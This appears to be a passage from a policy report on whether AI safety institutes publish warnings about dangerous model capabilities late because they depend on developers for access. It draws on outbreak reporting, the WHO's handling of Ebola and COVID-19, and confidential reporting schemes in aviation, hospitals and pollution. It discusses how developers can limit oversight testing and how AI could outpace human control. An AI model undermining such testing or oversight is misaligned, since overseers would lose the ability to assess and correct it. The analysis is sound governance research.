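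South Africa kept reporting after the penalty, and the same network of scientists announced two more Omicron lineages in April 2022. South Africa could not have hidden the original variant for long, because laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong were finding it in the same week and the scientists' field expects researchers to share genetic data quickly. The case shows that one penalty does not always stop reporting, but it does not show how a more secretive government would have acted.

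### Whether exposure to bans slows reporting

A single case cannot show whether a country reported an outbreak late because it was unwilling or because it was unable to report sooner. Many poorer countries lack the laboratories and staff to identify outbreaks quickly, so their reports will be slow even if they are honest. Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* (2019) examined how promptly countries reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 and found that unwillingness, not just inability, delayed reports.

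*Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (Talwar, Katz and colleagues, 2024) summarises research showing that countries especially vulnerable to trade or travel barriers tended to report outbreaks later, even after allowing for their capacity to detect them. Countries with stronger domestic political opposition also tended to report later. The paper cites surveys and interviews in which the officials responsible for notifying the WHO named fear of damage to trade and tourism as an important obstacle.

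The study is observational, so countries exposed to bans could differ from others in ways the controls miss. It may also understate the problem, because a dataset of reporting delays can include only outbreaks that somebody eventually discovered, not those a government successfully concealed. Ordinary shortages also matter. Field epidemiologists surveyed for *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) still described too few staff and too little laboratory capacity as substantial obstacles.

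The consequences of reporting meningitis changed twice in Africa, which allows a sharper test. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) followed meningitis reports from 54 countries. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a vaccine that many could not afford. Its officials reportedly concentrated on travellers from affected countries, so a country that reported cases could cause trouble for its own pilgrims. From 1996, an international group supplied subsidised vaccine to countries whose reported cases passed a threshold.

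The number of countries reporting meningitis fell under the Saudi rules and rose once vaccine was available. Compared with the trend before 1988, an extra 5% of countries stopped reporting each year in the first period, and the annual trend was 6.2 percentage points higher in the second. Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, showed no significant change in either period. With measles as a control, the rise remained clear, but the fall shrank to 3.4 points a year and was only weakly significant.

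The drop was steepest outside the "meningitis belt", the countries with a long history of epidemics. A country in the belt that suddenly reported nothing would have aroused suspicion, but one outside it could plausibly claim to have no cases. This is the pooling that Dye described for sellers with bad news.

The researchers caution that their data can't prove cause and effect. The vaccine scheme arrived together with a standard method for reporting meningitis. The new method probably explains part of the increase in reporting, but is unlikely to explain all of it, because reporting rose most outside the belt, where the method should have mattered less.

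Governments also have less reason to hide an outbreak when the news can come out without them. Since a reform of the health regulations in 2005, the WHO has been able to share news of a serious outbreak without the country's consent, using sources such as local media. Ge (2023), in *Empowered by Information*, found that countries with weak ties to the United States and its allies, which she expected to face the harshest border measures, then issued more official outbreak notices. Her measure counts notices but does not show how early they came. She also cites China's report of unusual pneumonia cases at the end of 2019 as an example of the new openness, whereas Talwar and colleagues say that local delays in reporting COVID-19 set back the global response by several weeks.

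### How far an AI company resembles a state

Unlike North Korea, an AI company has no treaty to leave, and it must obey the laws of the country where it operates. The American export controls of June 2026 took two Anthropic models off the market within a day, and Congress could make testing compulsory. The nuclear cases are therefore a poor guide to how far an American developer could defy the US government. They remain relevant while testing is voluntary, because a government's power to stop a product being sold does not give its testers a right to read the company's internal records.

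AI companies need customers and government goodwill, while North Korea could manage without either, which weakens the comparison between them. The comparison with disease reporting still holds, because Peru needed buyers for its fish, and in Worsnop's data the countries with the most to lose from trade and travel barriers were slower to report. Dependence on customers discourages a company from refusing a test only if the customers would hear about the refusal and object. It also increases the loss from a restriction, which gives the company more reason to avoid the test. The need for government goodwill is a better reason to expect cooperation, since officials who award contracts can notice a poor test even when the public can't.

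Disease is also the closer comparison because a country with an outbreak has usually done nothing wrong, whereas hidden plutonium was evidence that North Korea had broken its agreement. A developer whose model is found to be good at AI research has normally broken no rule either. An institute can therefore treat the developer as a partner with a problem and offer help, much as the vaccine scheme did. Carnegie and Carson (2023) note in *Scared to Share* that political and economic consequences deterred firms as well as states from disclosing information about outbreaks.

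However, outbreaks are harder to hide than AI research automation, because patients turn up in hospitals, journalists write about them and travellers carry the disease abroad. If fear of penalties delays reports even then, it could have a larger effect on the disclosure of evidence that exists only in a company's own logs. But the penalties in the historical cases were often far heavier than any an AI developer has faced.

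A company's lack of sovereignty also matters much less when the institute is foreign. Britain can restrict what an American company sells in Britain, but it has little power to make one hand over an unreleased model kept in the United States. AISI is in a weaker legal position than the IAEA, which can at least invoke a signed agreement. AISI can also lose access against a company's wishes, as the White House request in September showed. Google DeepMind is a partial exception among the American-owned developers, because its headquarters are in London and Parliament could impose duties on it directly. For the others, Iran's removal of 27 cameras may be the most useful precedent, since a company could likewise continue the basic tests and stop only the additional ones.

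## Whether dependence on access makes declarations late

Dependence on developers for access could delay AISI's declarations in two ways. Its staff need a developer's permission before they can examine an unreleased model, and waiting for permission takes time. They also know, when they decide what to publish, that AISI could lose its additional access in the way the IAEA lost its 27 cameras in Iran. That knowledge adds a further delay only if they hold back a finding to protect their access, and outsiders can rarely see them do that.

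### From a capability to a published declaration

The company in the earlier example starts using a model internally in January and releases it in July. Suppose the model can do most of the company's research work on 1 January, and the company gives the institute access on 1 June, a month before release. The test lengths below are the longest times in the AI Security Institute's tiers, with three weeks for the intensive tests. The other intervals are guesses.

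| Stage | Days | Complete on |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for access | 151 | 1 June |
| Light and standard tests | 28 | 29 June |
| Intensive tests | 21 | 20 July |
| Company corrects errors, institute decides | 21 | 10 August |
| Institute briefs ministers and publishes | 14 | 24 August |
| Total | 235 | |

Waiting for access takes up nearly two-thirds of the time, but the month of early access saves very little. If the company had refused early access, the institute could have started testing the public version on 1 July and published on 23 September, 30 days later than in the table, provided that the public version allowed the same tests. Access to the model while it was still internal would save much more. An institute that had such access at any time and tested every three months would wait about 45 days on average, which would cut the total to 129 days.

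The remaining 84 days have little to do with consent. The AI Security Institute has warned against basing strong claims on automated tests alone, so declaring after the first fortnight would go against its own advice.

### How far models move in the meantime

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results. Each model works on eight AI research tasks, while a separate AI agent, the same for every model, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on a single high-end chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task. A model scores 2 if it matches that attempt with half the computing.

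Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 4.4. Since December 2025 the score of the leading models has doubled about every three months, whereas before that it took 14. The quality of the final result, regardless of the computing used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no clear acceleration. The choice between these measures matters a great deal over 235 days:

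| Measure | Doubling time | Growth in 235 days |
|---|---|---|
| Computing efficiency, fastest plausible trend | 1.7 months | 23 times |
| Computing efficiency, central estimate | 3.0 months | 6 times |
| Computing efficiency, slowest plausible trend | 5.0 months | 2.9 times |
| Quality of the final result | 14.6 months | 1.4 times |

On the central estimate, a declaration in late August about a model from January would describe a model six times less efficient than the leading models at that time. The institute's own 84 days would account for a factor of 1.9, and the wait for access for a factor of 3.1. By the quality measure, the declaration would still be a fair description of what AI could do.

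Neither measure shows how much faster a company's research goes. The tasks run on one chip and have a quick, reliable score. Real research often lacks such a score. When the researchers withheld it on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. The sixfold figure is therefore best read as the change in one part of AI research.

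### What the published dates show

The public can compare the day a model came out with the day an institute reported on it. Both dates are known, at least roughly, for these models:

| Model | Release | Institute's report | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 28 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 40 |
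| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 31 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | About 14 |

All the reports came out two to seven weeks after release, which is late for a customer deciding whether to use the model. The findings did not necessarily reach governments late, because AISI and its American counterpart tested the two 2024 models before release, and officials could have known the results by then.

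DeepSeek V3.1 is the only open model in the table. CAISI could download it on the first day without permission, but still took longer to report on it than AISI took on four of the five closed models. The comparison is weak, because CAISI covered three DeepSeek models in one evaluation and had no launch date to meet, but it suggests that weeks of delay are normal even when an institute doesn't need consent. The longest gap, for Mythos 5.1, includes the period when the White House wanted American testers to go first.

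The gap is longer when measured from what a company says it knew before release. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), preliminary evidence on 7 August that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities led the company to tighten security around the model. AISI published its support for the "Critical" rating 116 days later, on 1 December. A lack of access explains little of that gap, since AISI had tested the model before its public release. AISI also had to meet a higher standard than "preliminary evidence", and its finding covered a second model that was not released until November.

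These dates don't let outsiders measure the largest part of the mechanical delay, the 151 days in the example, because companies seldom announce when a capability first appeared in internal use.

### When an institute should declare

Caution can be put into a formula too. Let *r* be the institute's estimate of the probability that a model has crossed a threshold. The institute weighs three costs, measured in the same units:

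- *F*, the cost of a false alarm;
- *M*, the cost of staying silent when the model has crossed the threshold;
- *V*, the value of the future access it would lose by declaring.

Leave out V at first. A declaration is wrong with probability 1 − r, so its expected cost is (1 − r)F. Silence has an expected cost of rM. The institute should declare when silence costs more, which happens when:

r > F / (F + M)

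Now suppose developers would punish a false alarm by cutting access but would accept a correct declaration. A false alarm then costs F + V, and the rule becomes:

r > (F + V) / (F + V + M)

Developers who fear restrictions have no reason to be so forgiving, because a correct finding can hurt them just as much. If they cut access after any declaration, right or wrong, the institute loses V in both cases. Declaring then costs (1 − r)F + V, and the institute should do it only when:

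r > (F + V) / (F + M)

With invented values of 20 for F and 80 for M, the probability that the institute needs before it declares rises as follows:

| V | Access lost only after a false alarm | Access lost after any declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 33% | 40% |
| 40 | 43% | 60% |
| 80 | 56% | 100% |

An institute that is certain of its finding will always declare it if developers punish only errors, but will stay silent if they punish all bad news and the institute has enough to lose.

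A higher bar delays the declaration when evidence arrives gradually. If the institute starts at r = 10% and each month's evidence doubles the odds that the model has crossed the threshold, r reaches 20% after about five weeks and 40% after about eleven. Taking a V of 20 into account would therefore delay the declaration by six weeks. At TasteVal's central rate, the leading models would become 1.4 times as efficient in that time.

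### How well the rule fits an institute

The rule applies to a final decision, but an institute can wait a month and decide again. The rule also depends on silence protecting access. If an institute stayed silent and the danger became known some other way, the institute might lose its credibility, and with it developers' reason for giving it access. M is based on the assumption that a declaration would do some good. If the government would ignore the declaration, staying silent does little harm.

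V is also hard to estimate. Developers kept supplying models after AISI reported adverse findings between 2024 and 2026, which suggests that V is low for findings that lead to no restriction. V might be higher for a declaration on AI research automation, because a restriction would be more likely to follow. But such a declaration might also persuade Parliament or Congress to make access compulsory, in which case the institute would gain access by declaring and V would be negative.

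F depends on how broad the resulting restriction is. In the week after OpenAI tightened security around its Astra models in August, their computing use in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59%, but other models used about 85% of the computing this freed. Mistakenly restricting a single model might therefore waste less than people expect, but a mistaken halt to all large training runs would leave the company with nowhere to move its computing.

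Including V isn't necessarily improper. An institute that gives up its access to make one announcement may miss a worse danger later, so some delay could be in the public interest. But developers decide how large V is, so a company that wants fewer declarations only has to make it known that it would react badly to one.

An institute can limit this influence by setting its thresholds before it tests. The AI Security Institute once said it aimed to define in advance which results would count as crossing each threshold. Once staff had published such a definition, they would find it harder to come up with new reasons to doubt a result that crossed the threshold. The definition would not speed up access, and it might make a company less willing to grant it.

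### OpenAI reports on itself

The most detailed public evidence on AI research automation in 2026 came from companies. On 6 September, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research organisation was getting 3.1 working days of agent activity for each day of human work. The company also reported that planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output, and that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention.

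The sequel of 18 November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that in October the company's agents finished, without anyone stepping in, an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks also changed, so better delegation may explain part of the rise. The 46% covers only delegated tasks of that length, so it does not mean that AI does half of OpenAI's research.

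OpenAI volunteered the kind of record that a company afraid of restrictions should want to hide. It also said that the law should require every company to report its progress publicly. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, at about the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. A company that favours rules for everyone has less to lose from a finding that helps bring them about.

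But OpenAI chose the measures and used its own AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded, and no government had said that a particular figure would lead to a restriction. Anthropic went further in one respect by letting METR assess whether Anthropic's research had sped up. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance was likely to explain most of the increase. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

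By early December, neither AISI nor its American counterpart had declared that AI research automation had crossed a threshold. If ai-monitor's German blog post *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) is right, OpenAI had done so on its own scale by classifying GPT-6.2 Astra as its first model in the "High" category for AI self-improvement.

### AISI's letter of 29 November

AISI did issue a warning about the use of AI to build AI, in a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that the government published under the name of the AI Security Institute (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that director Henry de Zoete and research director Nate Burnikell wrote that nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably do what its developers want. They also thought that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement, had come much closer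 in recent months.

The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes AISI's central judgement. AISI believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. That is a forecast of a danger, whereas a declaration would state that a named capability had crossed a defined line.

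This wording might show an institute softening its message to keep its access, but it fits weak evidence equally well. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* on the subject gives reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up. AISI also had no published threshold for research automation on which to base a declaration. Under the rule in the example, an institute with no access to protect should speak out at a probability of 20%. Most people would describe that as highly uncertain, so a bold institute may be right to issue a hedged early warning.

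The letter is better evidence on mechanical delay. It came 84 days after OpenAI's announcement about its research intern, but only 11 days after the November figures, some of which it apparently used. It also cited Anthropic's figure for August, when AI led 26% of the company's research and development work, up from under 1% in February. That figure was about three months old when the Prime Minister received the letter. AISI could evidently write quickly once companies had published their numbers, but it still depended on them to publish.

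### Private warnings

An institute can warn ministers long before it tells the public. In the dated example, it could brief them on 29 June, when the standard tests end, instead of waiting for publication on 24 August. Ministers would then learn of the danger two days before the model went on sale and 56 days before the public did.

The best argument that access makes warnings earlier is that an institute without it would know nothing on 29 June. If early findings from testing led the government to negotiate a delay or stronger safeguards, the public might be better off than with a prompt declaration by an institute that had to wait for the release. Judging AISI by its publication dates alone would miss this benefit.

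A private warning also makes a public one less urgent. Suppose a briefing lets the government prevent 50 of the 80 units of harm in M. Staying silent in public then risks only the remaining 30. With F still at 20 and no access at stake, the institute should declare once it is 40% sure, instead of 20%. If any public declaration would lose it access worth 20 units, but the briefing would not, it should wait until it is 80% sure. Dependence on access may therefore lead the institute to warn the government early but declare publicly late.

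The remaining harm from keeping a finding private falls mainly on people who weren't told about it. Other governments, hospitals and companies can't prepare for a danger they haven't heard about, and outside scientists can't find mistakes in a finding they haven't seen. Ministers may also do nothing and escape criticism for it. But a private finding still harms the developer if ministers act on it, so confidentiality only partly protects access.

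The November letter became public almost at once. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham received it the day before he quoted it to a parliamentary committee, and he promised to release it that afternoon. The government also released *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), its call for countries to agree that humans must always control AI.

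Discussions in government probably began before the letter. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter was dated, and AISI had its primer ready for publication on the 30th. The public record does not show whether AISI had already warned ministers in the summer.

### Ebola, 2014

Journalists obtained internal World Health Organization records that give a rare view of such deliberations. The WHO depends on governments to admit its staff and share their data, much as AISI depends on developers for access. Until 2025, its strongest formal warning was the declaration of a public health emergency of international concern.

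The WHO publicly reported Ebola in Guinea on 23 March 2014 and declared an emergency on 8 August, 138 days later. By then it had counted about 1,700 cases and more than 900 deaths, mostly in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

Emails and memos that the Associated Press published in March 2015 show that senior WHO staff discussed declaring an emergency over Ebola in early June 2014. A memo for Director-General Margaret Chan, dated 10 June, warned that the disease might spread to more countries. It also advised that declaring an emergency, or even calling the expert committee that considers one, could look like "a hostile act" and damage the WHO's collaboration with the affected countries. That damage is V, and the memo records the WHO weighing it. The WHO declared the emergency 59 days after the memo.

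Staff had other worries too, including harm to the countries' economies and to the pilgrimage to Mecca. The WHO was also mindful that critics had accused it of exaggerating the 2009 flu pandemic. Officials defended the delay by arguing that a declaration tends to bring travel bans instead of money and staff. These reasons for delay would exist even if the WHO had a guaranteed right of entry.

An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB, concluded in July 2015 that the delay was unjustifiable. The loss of cooperation feared in the memo did not happen. Liberia and Sierra Leone had declared their own national emergencies by 8 August 2014, and the WHO kept working in all three countries. But the governments were desperate for help by then, and might have reacted differently to a declaration in June.

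### COVID-19, January 2020

In January 2020 the WHO lacked information as well as freedom to speak. In recordings of internal meetings, reported by the Associated Press in June 2020, officials complained that China was giving them too little data to assess the new virus. The WHO's chief representative in China said the organisation was getting some information only 15 minutes before state television broadcast it. A Chinese government laboratory decoded the virus's genome on 2 January and others did so within days, but the authorities released it only after a team in Shanghai posted it online on 11 January.

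The WHO publicly praised China's openness. The Associated Press concluded from the recordings that officials did this partly to coax more information out of the government. An outsider who believed the praise would have thought the WHO better informed than it was. This harm from dependence is subtler than delay, and an AI institute would cause it too if it thanked a developer for excellent cooperation after a poor test.

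The link to the declaration itself is weaker. The WHO's expert committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether the outbreak met the criteria. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus did not declare an emergency at that point. He travelled to Beijing, where he sought agreement for a visit by an international team of experts. He declared an emergency on 30 January, after the committee met again. Confirmed cases rose from about 580 to about 7,800 in that week.

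The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the WHO's actions, thought in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a declaration by 22 January. On that view, eight days of the delay were avoidable. The committee members' disagreement about the evidence is enough to explain those days. Many governments also did little for weeks after the declaration, so an earlier one might not have changed much.

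The WHO had treated China differently during the SARS outbreak of 2003. It advised against travel to Hong Kong and Guangdong province, and its director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, publicly criticised China for its lack of openness. Within a month, China dismissed its health minister and began to report far more cases. The WHO depended on China's consent then too, so its leaders' willingness to risk a quarrel and the number of cases already appearing outside China may matter as much as that dependence.

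### Declaring from public evidence

An institute can sometimes reach a conclusion without a company's permission. Jaffe and Sherburn tested Opus 5.5 in October, within about five weeks of its release. Their 42 attempts cost an average of $282 each, or roughly $12,000 in total, which any government could afford. The model refused to work on one of the eight tasks, which is one of the usual limits of testing a public version.

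Trends can also support a warning about systems that nobody outside the developer has seen. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing model of AI progress. The model's probability that better research judgement alone would set off runaway improvement rose from 51% to 88%. In the earlier example with a V of 40, that rise alone would have changed the decision of an institute that needed 60% certainty about such an outcome. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, partly because it assumes that progress on their small tasks carries over to much larger-scale research.

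Public evidence will often be enough to support a declaration about hacking. An institute could also use it to make a declaration about AI research automation, but the company could reply that outsiders had misjudged its work, and only the company would have the records to settle the dispute. A prudent institute would expect that reply and wait for better evidence. In this case, dependence on access delays a declaration by keeping r low, even if the staff don't fear retaliation.

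### Whether declarations are systematically late

The evidence makes systematic lateness plausible but doesn't show it. Showing it would require a series of cases in which an institute had enough evidence to declare but waited longer than it would have if its access had been secure. The closest example is the Ebola memo, which concerns one decision in another field. No comparable record exists for AISI or CAISI. AISI published five unfavourable reports in about four months, followed by a warning to the Prime Minister, which counts against the idea that it is generally timid. But none of those publications led to a restriction, so they were only a weak test of its courage.

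The mechanical delay has better support. When a capability appears first in internal use, an institute without a right of access can't begin testing until the company lets it, publishes figures or releases the model. By the arithmetic above, that wait can easily be longer than the institute's own work takes. Guaranteed access would not make institutes prompt, though, since they publish weeks after release even when they need no permission. Bank supervisors have also been slow despite full access to a bank's books.

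AISI could make this question easier to answer by keeping a dated log for each model. The log would record when the company first used the model internally, when testers got access, when they reached their main finding, when ministers heard of it and when the public did. A long gap between internal use and access would suggest that the developer caused the delay, while a long gap between the finding and its publication would suggest that the institute or ministers did. The institute could publish the log a year later, when the dates would reveal little about the company's plans.

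## Limits on how reported information may be used: aviation, medicine and pollution

Developers might tell institutes about dangers sooner if they had less to fear from doing so. American regulators found pilots, airlines, hospitals and factories similarly reluctant to report problems. They responded by promising to reduce penalties or not to use some of the reported information. The oldest and best-documented of these schemes covers mistakes in flight.

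### The crash of 1974 and the regulator's first attempt

On 1 December 1974 a Trans World Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud misunderstood a controller's clearance. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and just missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for telling other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts. Linda Connell, who later ran the scheme that followed, says in *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview with the pilots' association AOPA, that United had also told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which did not know what to do with the information.

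In spring 1975 the FAA invited people in aviation to report incidents to the agency. It offered to waive disciplinary action against anyone who reported in time, except in cases of crime, accident, recklessness, wilful misconduct or gross negligence.

Pilots and controllers had little reason to trust the FAA's offer, because the agency could fine them or suspend their licences and had a poor record. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes an earlier FAA scheme for reporting near misses, which ran from 1968 to 1971. The FAA withdrew protection for people who reported after about a year, and so few reports came in afterwards that it ended the scheme. Participants in the FAA's near-miss research also believed that the agency had manipulated or left out data they supplied.

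Connell says the 1975 scheme received no reports in its first six months. The pilots' union told the FAA that reports could not go to the FAA itself, and in August 1975 the FAA agreed to hand the work to NASA. NASA does aviation research and has no power to discipline anyone. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, with FAA funding.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received 1,464 reports in its first three months (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*). Eisenbraun puts the increase over the FAA's own scheme at about tenfold. The FAA had already offered a similar waiver, so the increase is good evidence that people care who receives their reports. But another change may also have contributed. Before recommending the new system to their members, aviation organisations insisted that its database leave out the names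 of airlines and the make and model of aircraft.

### How the reporting system works

Anyone in aviation can send NASA a report of something unsafe. Analysts first look for reports of crimes, which they refer to the Justice Department, and of accidents, which they refer to the National Transportation Safety Board. The FAA also receives these reports, with the reporter's name attached. For all other reports, the analysts may telephone the reporter for details. They then detach the strip with the reporter's name, stamp it with the date and send it back, keeping no copy. They also remove other identifying details, so many incidents in the database are listed at an imaginary airport called ZZZ. The FAA promises not to ask who filed a report, and its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) says that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA.

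William Reynard, a former director of the system, distinguishes two promises. The first is that the FAA will not use a report, or anything derived from it, to take action against anyone. The second is that it will waive the penalty for the event itself, even if it learns of the event another way. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard considered the first promise essential but thought such a system might succeed without the second.

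The second promise is much narrower. The FAA will impose no fine or suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the person lacked qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

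The FAA can still record that a violation took place, and the person would then lose the waiver next time. The stamped strip proves that the reporter met the deadline. Because that deadline is ten days, pilots often have to decide whether to file before they know whether anyone noticed. If they could wait until the FAA contacted them, they would need to file only when caught.

### Reports and results

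The designers of the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) expected 2,000 reports a year, but it soon received more than 5,000. The annual figure was about 32,000 by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), and 106,087 in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. By April 2026 the system had received over 2.3 million reports in total.

Warnings have not kept pace with reports. In the system's first quarter of operation, NASA issued 130 alerts about possible hazards, one for every 11 reports. In February 2026 it issued 36, one for every 246. Some of the growth in reports probably comes from people filing to protect themselves, since Connell says that only about 42% of reports have nothing to do with infractions. Until 1979, one report protected everybody involved in an incident. Now each person must file their own, so several reports may describe the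 same event.

Still, many reports have led to safety fixes. A controller cleared one pilot, who was flying by sight on a moonless night near Las Vegas, to descend to 3,500 feet. The pilot asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before he learned that it was 4,800 feet. His report was the second of its kind, and the FAA changed the local procedure after NASA passed it on. In 2023 Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" so that crews would not mistake closed pavement for an open taxiway. NASA also says the reporting system contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which keeps crews from distractions at critical stages of a flight.

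These cases show that the information reached people who could use it, but not how many lives it saved. Reynard conceded that nobody can document an accident that did not happen. The early figures are a fair measure of usefulness. NASA received 108 replies to its first 130 alerts, and 70 of them reported that somebody was taking action.

### Airline flight data

Flight recorders can capture problems that pilots don't notice and so can't report. From 1995 the FAA sponsored a trial in which four large airlines routinely analysed recordings from ordinary flights. According to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2000), aircraft approaching major American cities were descending too fast near the ground much more often than anyone had realised. Telling pilots about the problem made such descents less frequent, and the FAA changed the approach procedures at one airport.

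Airlines and pilots said they would leave voluntary flight-data programmes unless the FAA limited its use of the data by regulation. The agency first proposed to give up "punitive" enforcement but keep "remedial" enforcement, for example where the data showed that an operator or aircraft was not fit to fly. Most commenters objected strongly to this exception, and the agency dropped it. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) bars the agency from using data from an approved programme in any enforcement action against the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

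The FAA gave up only some of its power to act against airlines. Airlines keep the records of individual flights but must send the FAA summaries, which the agency said it would use to decide where to send inspectors. It can still act on what the inspectors see. It can also withdraw approval from an airline that fails to correct a problem, which ends the protection for later data. When the rule came out, 12 of the about 30 airlines that the FAA thought might seek approval already had programmes.

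### Hospitals

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine estimated in *To Err Is Human* that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. Doctors feared that patients' lawyers would use any written record of an error against them. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send their analyses of errors to expert bodies called patient safety organisations, which cannot themselves be regulators. Courts generally cannot order the release of this material or admit it as evidence, and anyone who leaks it risks a fine, though there is a narrow exception for evidence of a crime.

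The act protects a hospital's later study of why an error happened but not the patient's medical record or other original documents, so an injured patient can still sue using the facts in those documents.

Hospitals work with patient safety organizations voluntarily. The inspector general of the US health department reported in *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019) that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with one. Of those, 80% said its feedback had helped prevent further harm. This is the hospitals' own opinion, which is weaker evidence than a fall in injuries would be.

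### Factories

Companies report their own violations directly to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Its Audit Policy, issued in 1995 and revised in 2000, divides a fine into two parts. One recovers the money the company saved by breaking the rule, and the other is punitive and depends on the gravity of the violation. A company that meets all nine of the policy's conditions pays none of the punitive part. If it meets every condition except having found the violation through a systematic audit, it pays a quarter of that part.

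Suppose a factory saved $200,000 by not installing a filter and faces a further $500,000 penalty for the seriousness of the violation. It would owe the full $700,000 if an inspector found the violation. If the factory reported the violation itself and met all the EPA's conditions, it would owe $200,000, or $325,000 if the only condition it missed was having a systematic audit. In both self-reporting cases, the EPA will generally not recommend criminal prosecution of the company.

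The company must find the violation voluntarily, before the government or a private plaintiff would have, and disclose it within 21 days. It must normally correct the problem within 60 days, prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the agency. The policy excludes repeat violations, breaches of existing orders and violations that caused serious harm.

By October 1999 about 670 organisations had disclosed violations at more than 2,700 facilities. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) doubted that this amounted to success. They compared violations disclosed under the policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement, and found that the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor. Companies mostly disclosed reporting and record-keeping failures, and much less often illegal emissions.

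Companies may have been hiding their worst violations, but the policy's terms could produce the same pattern. The policy excludes violations involving serious harm and those a company discovers through legally required monitoring, which is how many emissions breaches come to light. The finding therefore does not prove concealment, but it does show that regulators can receive many disclosures and still learn little about the most serious dangers.

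*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them, and also if the EPA had offered them immunity. Leniency therefore seems to work best when there is a real chance that regulators will discover the violation, as the theory of lower penalties for self-reporters predicts. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators later gave less scrutiny to companies that had disclosed, and that these companies' compliance and environmental performance improved. But companies chose whether to disclose, so those that did may already have been more serious about improving.

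### The working parts

The four schemes combine the same few parts differently:

| | Pilots' reports | Flight data | Hospitals | Factories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | NASA, which cannot punish | FAA, summaries only | Patient safety organisations | EPA, which can punish |
| Use limit | No enforcement use of reports; some penalties waived | No enforcement use of data | Barred from most legal proceedings | Punitive fines cut or waived |
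| Confidentiality | Names removed | Shielded from public disclosure | Legal privilege | Little |
| Deadline | 10 days | None; regular summaries | None | 21 days |
| Main exclusions | Crimes, accidents, deliberate acts, incompetence | Criminal or deliberate acts | Some crimes, original records | Serious harm, repeat violations |

A neutral receiver and confidentiality support each other, because the FAA cannot misuse a name it never gets. Together they may also make a generous waiver less necessary. Reporting collapsed when the FAA withdrew immunity from its own near-miss scheme, but it kept growing after the FAA narrowed the NASA waiver in 1979 and left confidentiality intact. Two cases are not enough to establish this, especially since the narrower waiver gave each person a reason to file separately, which could have increased the number of reports.

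Limits on use also differ in scope. The FAA may not use information derived from a pilot's report to build a case, but it may use airline summaries to direct its inspectors to the evidence. Airlines accepted this arrangement, but a developer might not if it thought officials would use a confidential test to decide where to look next.

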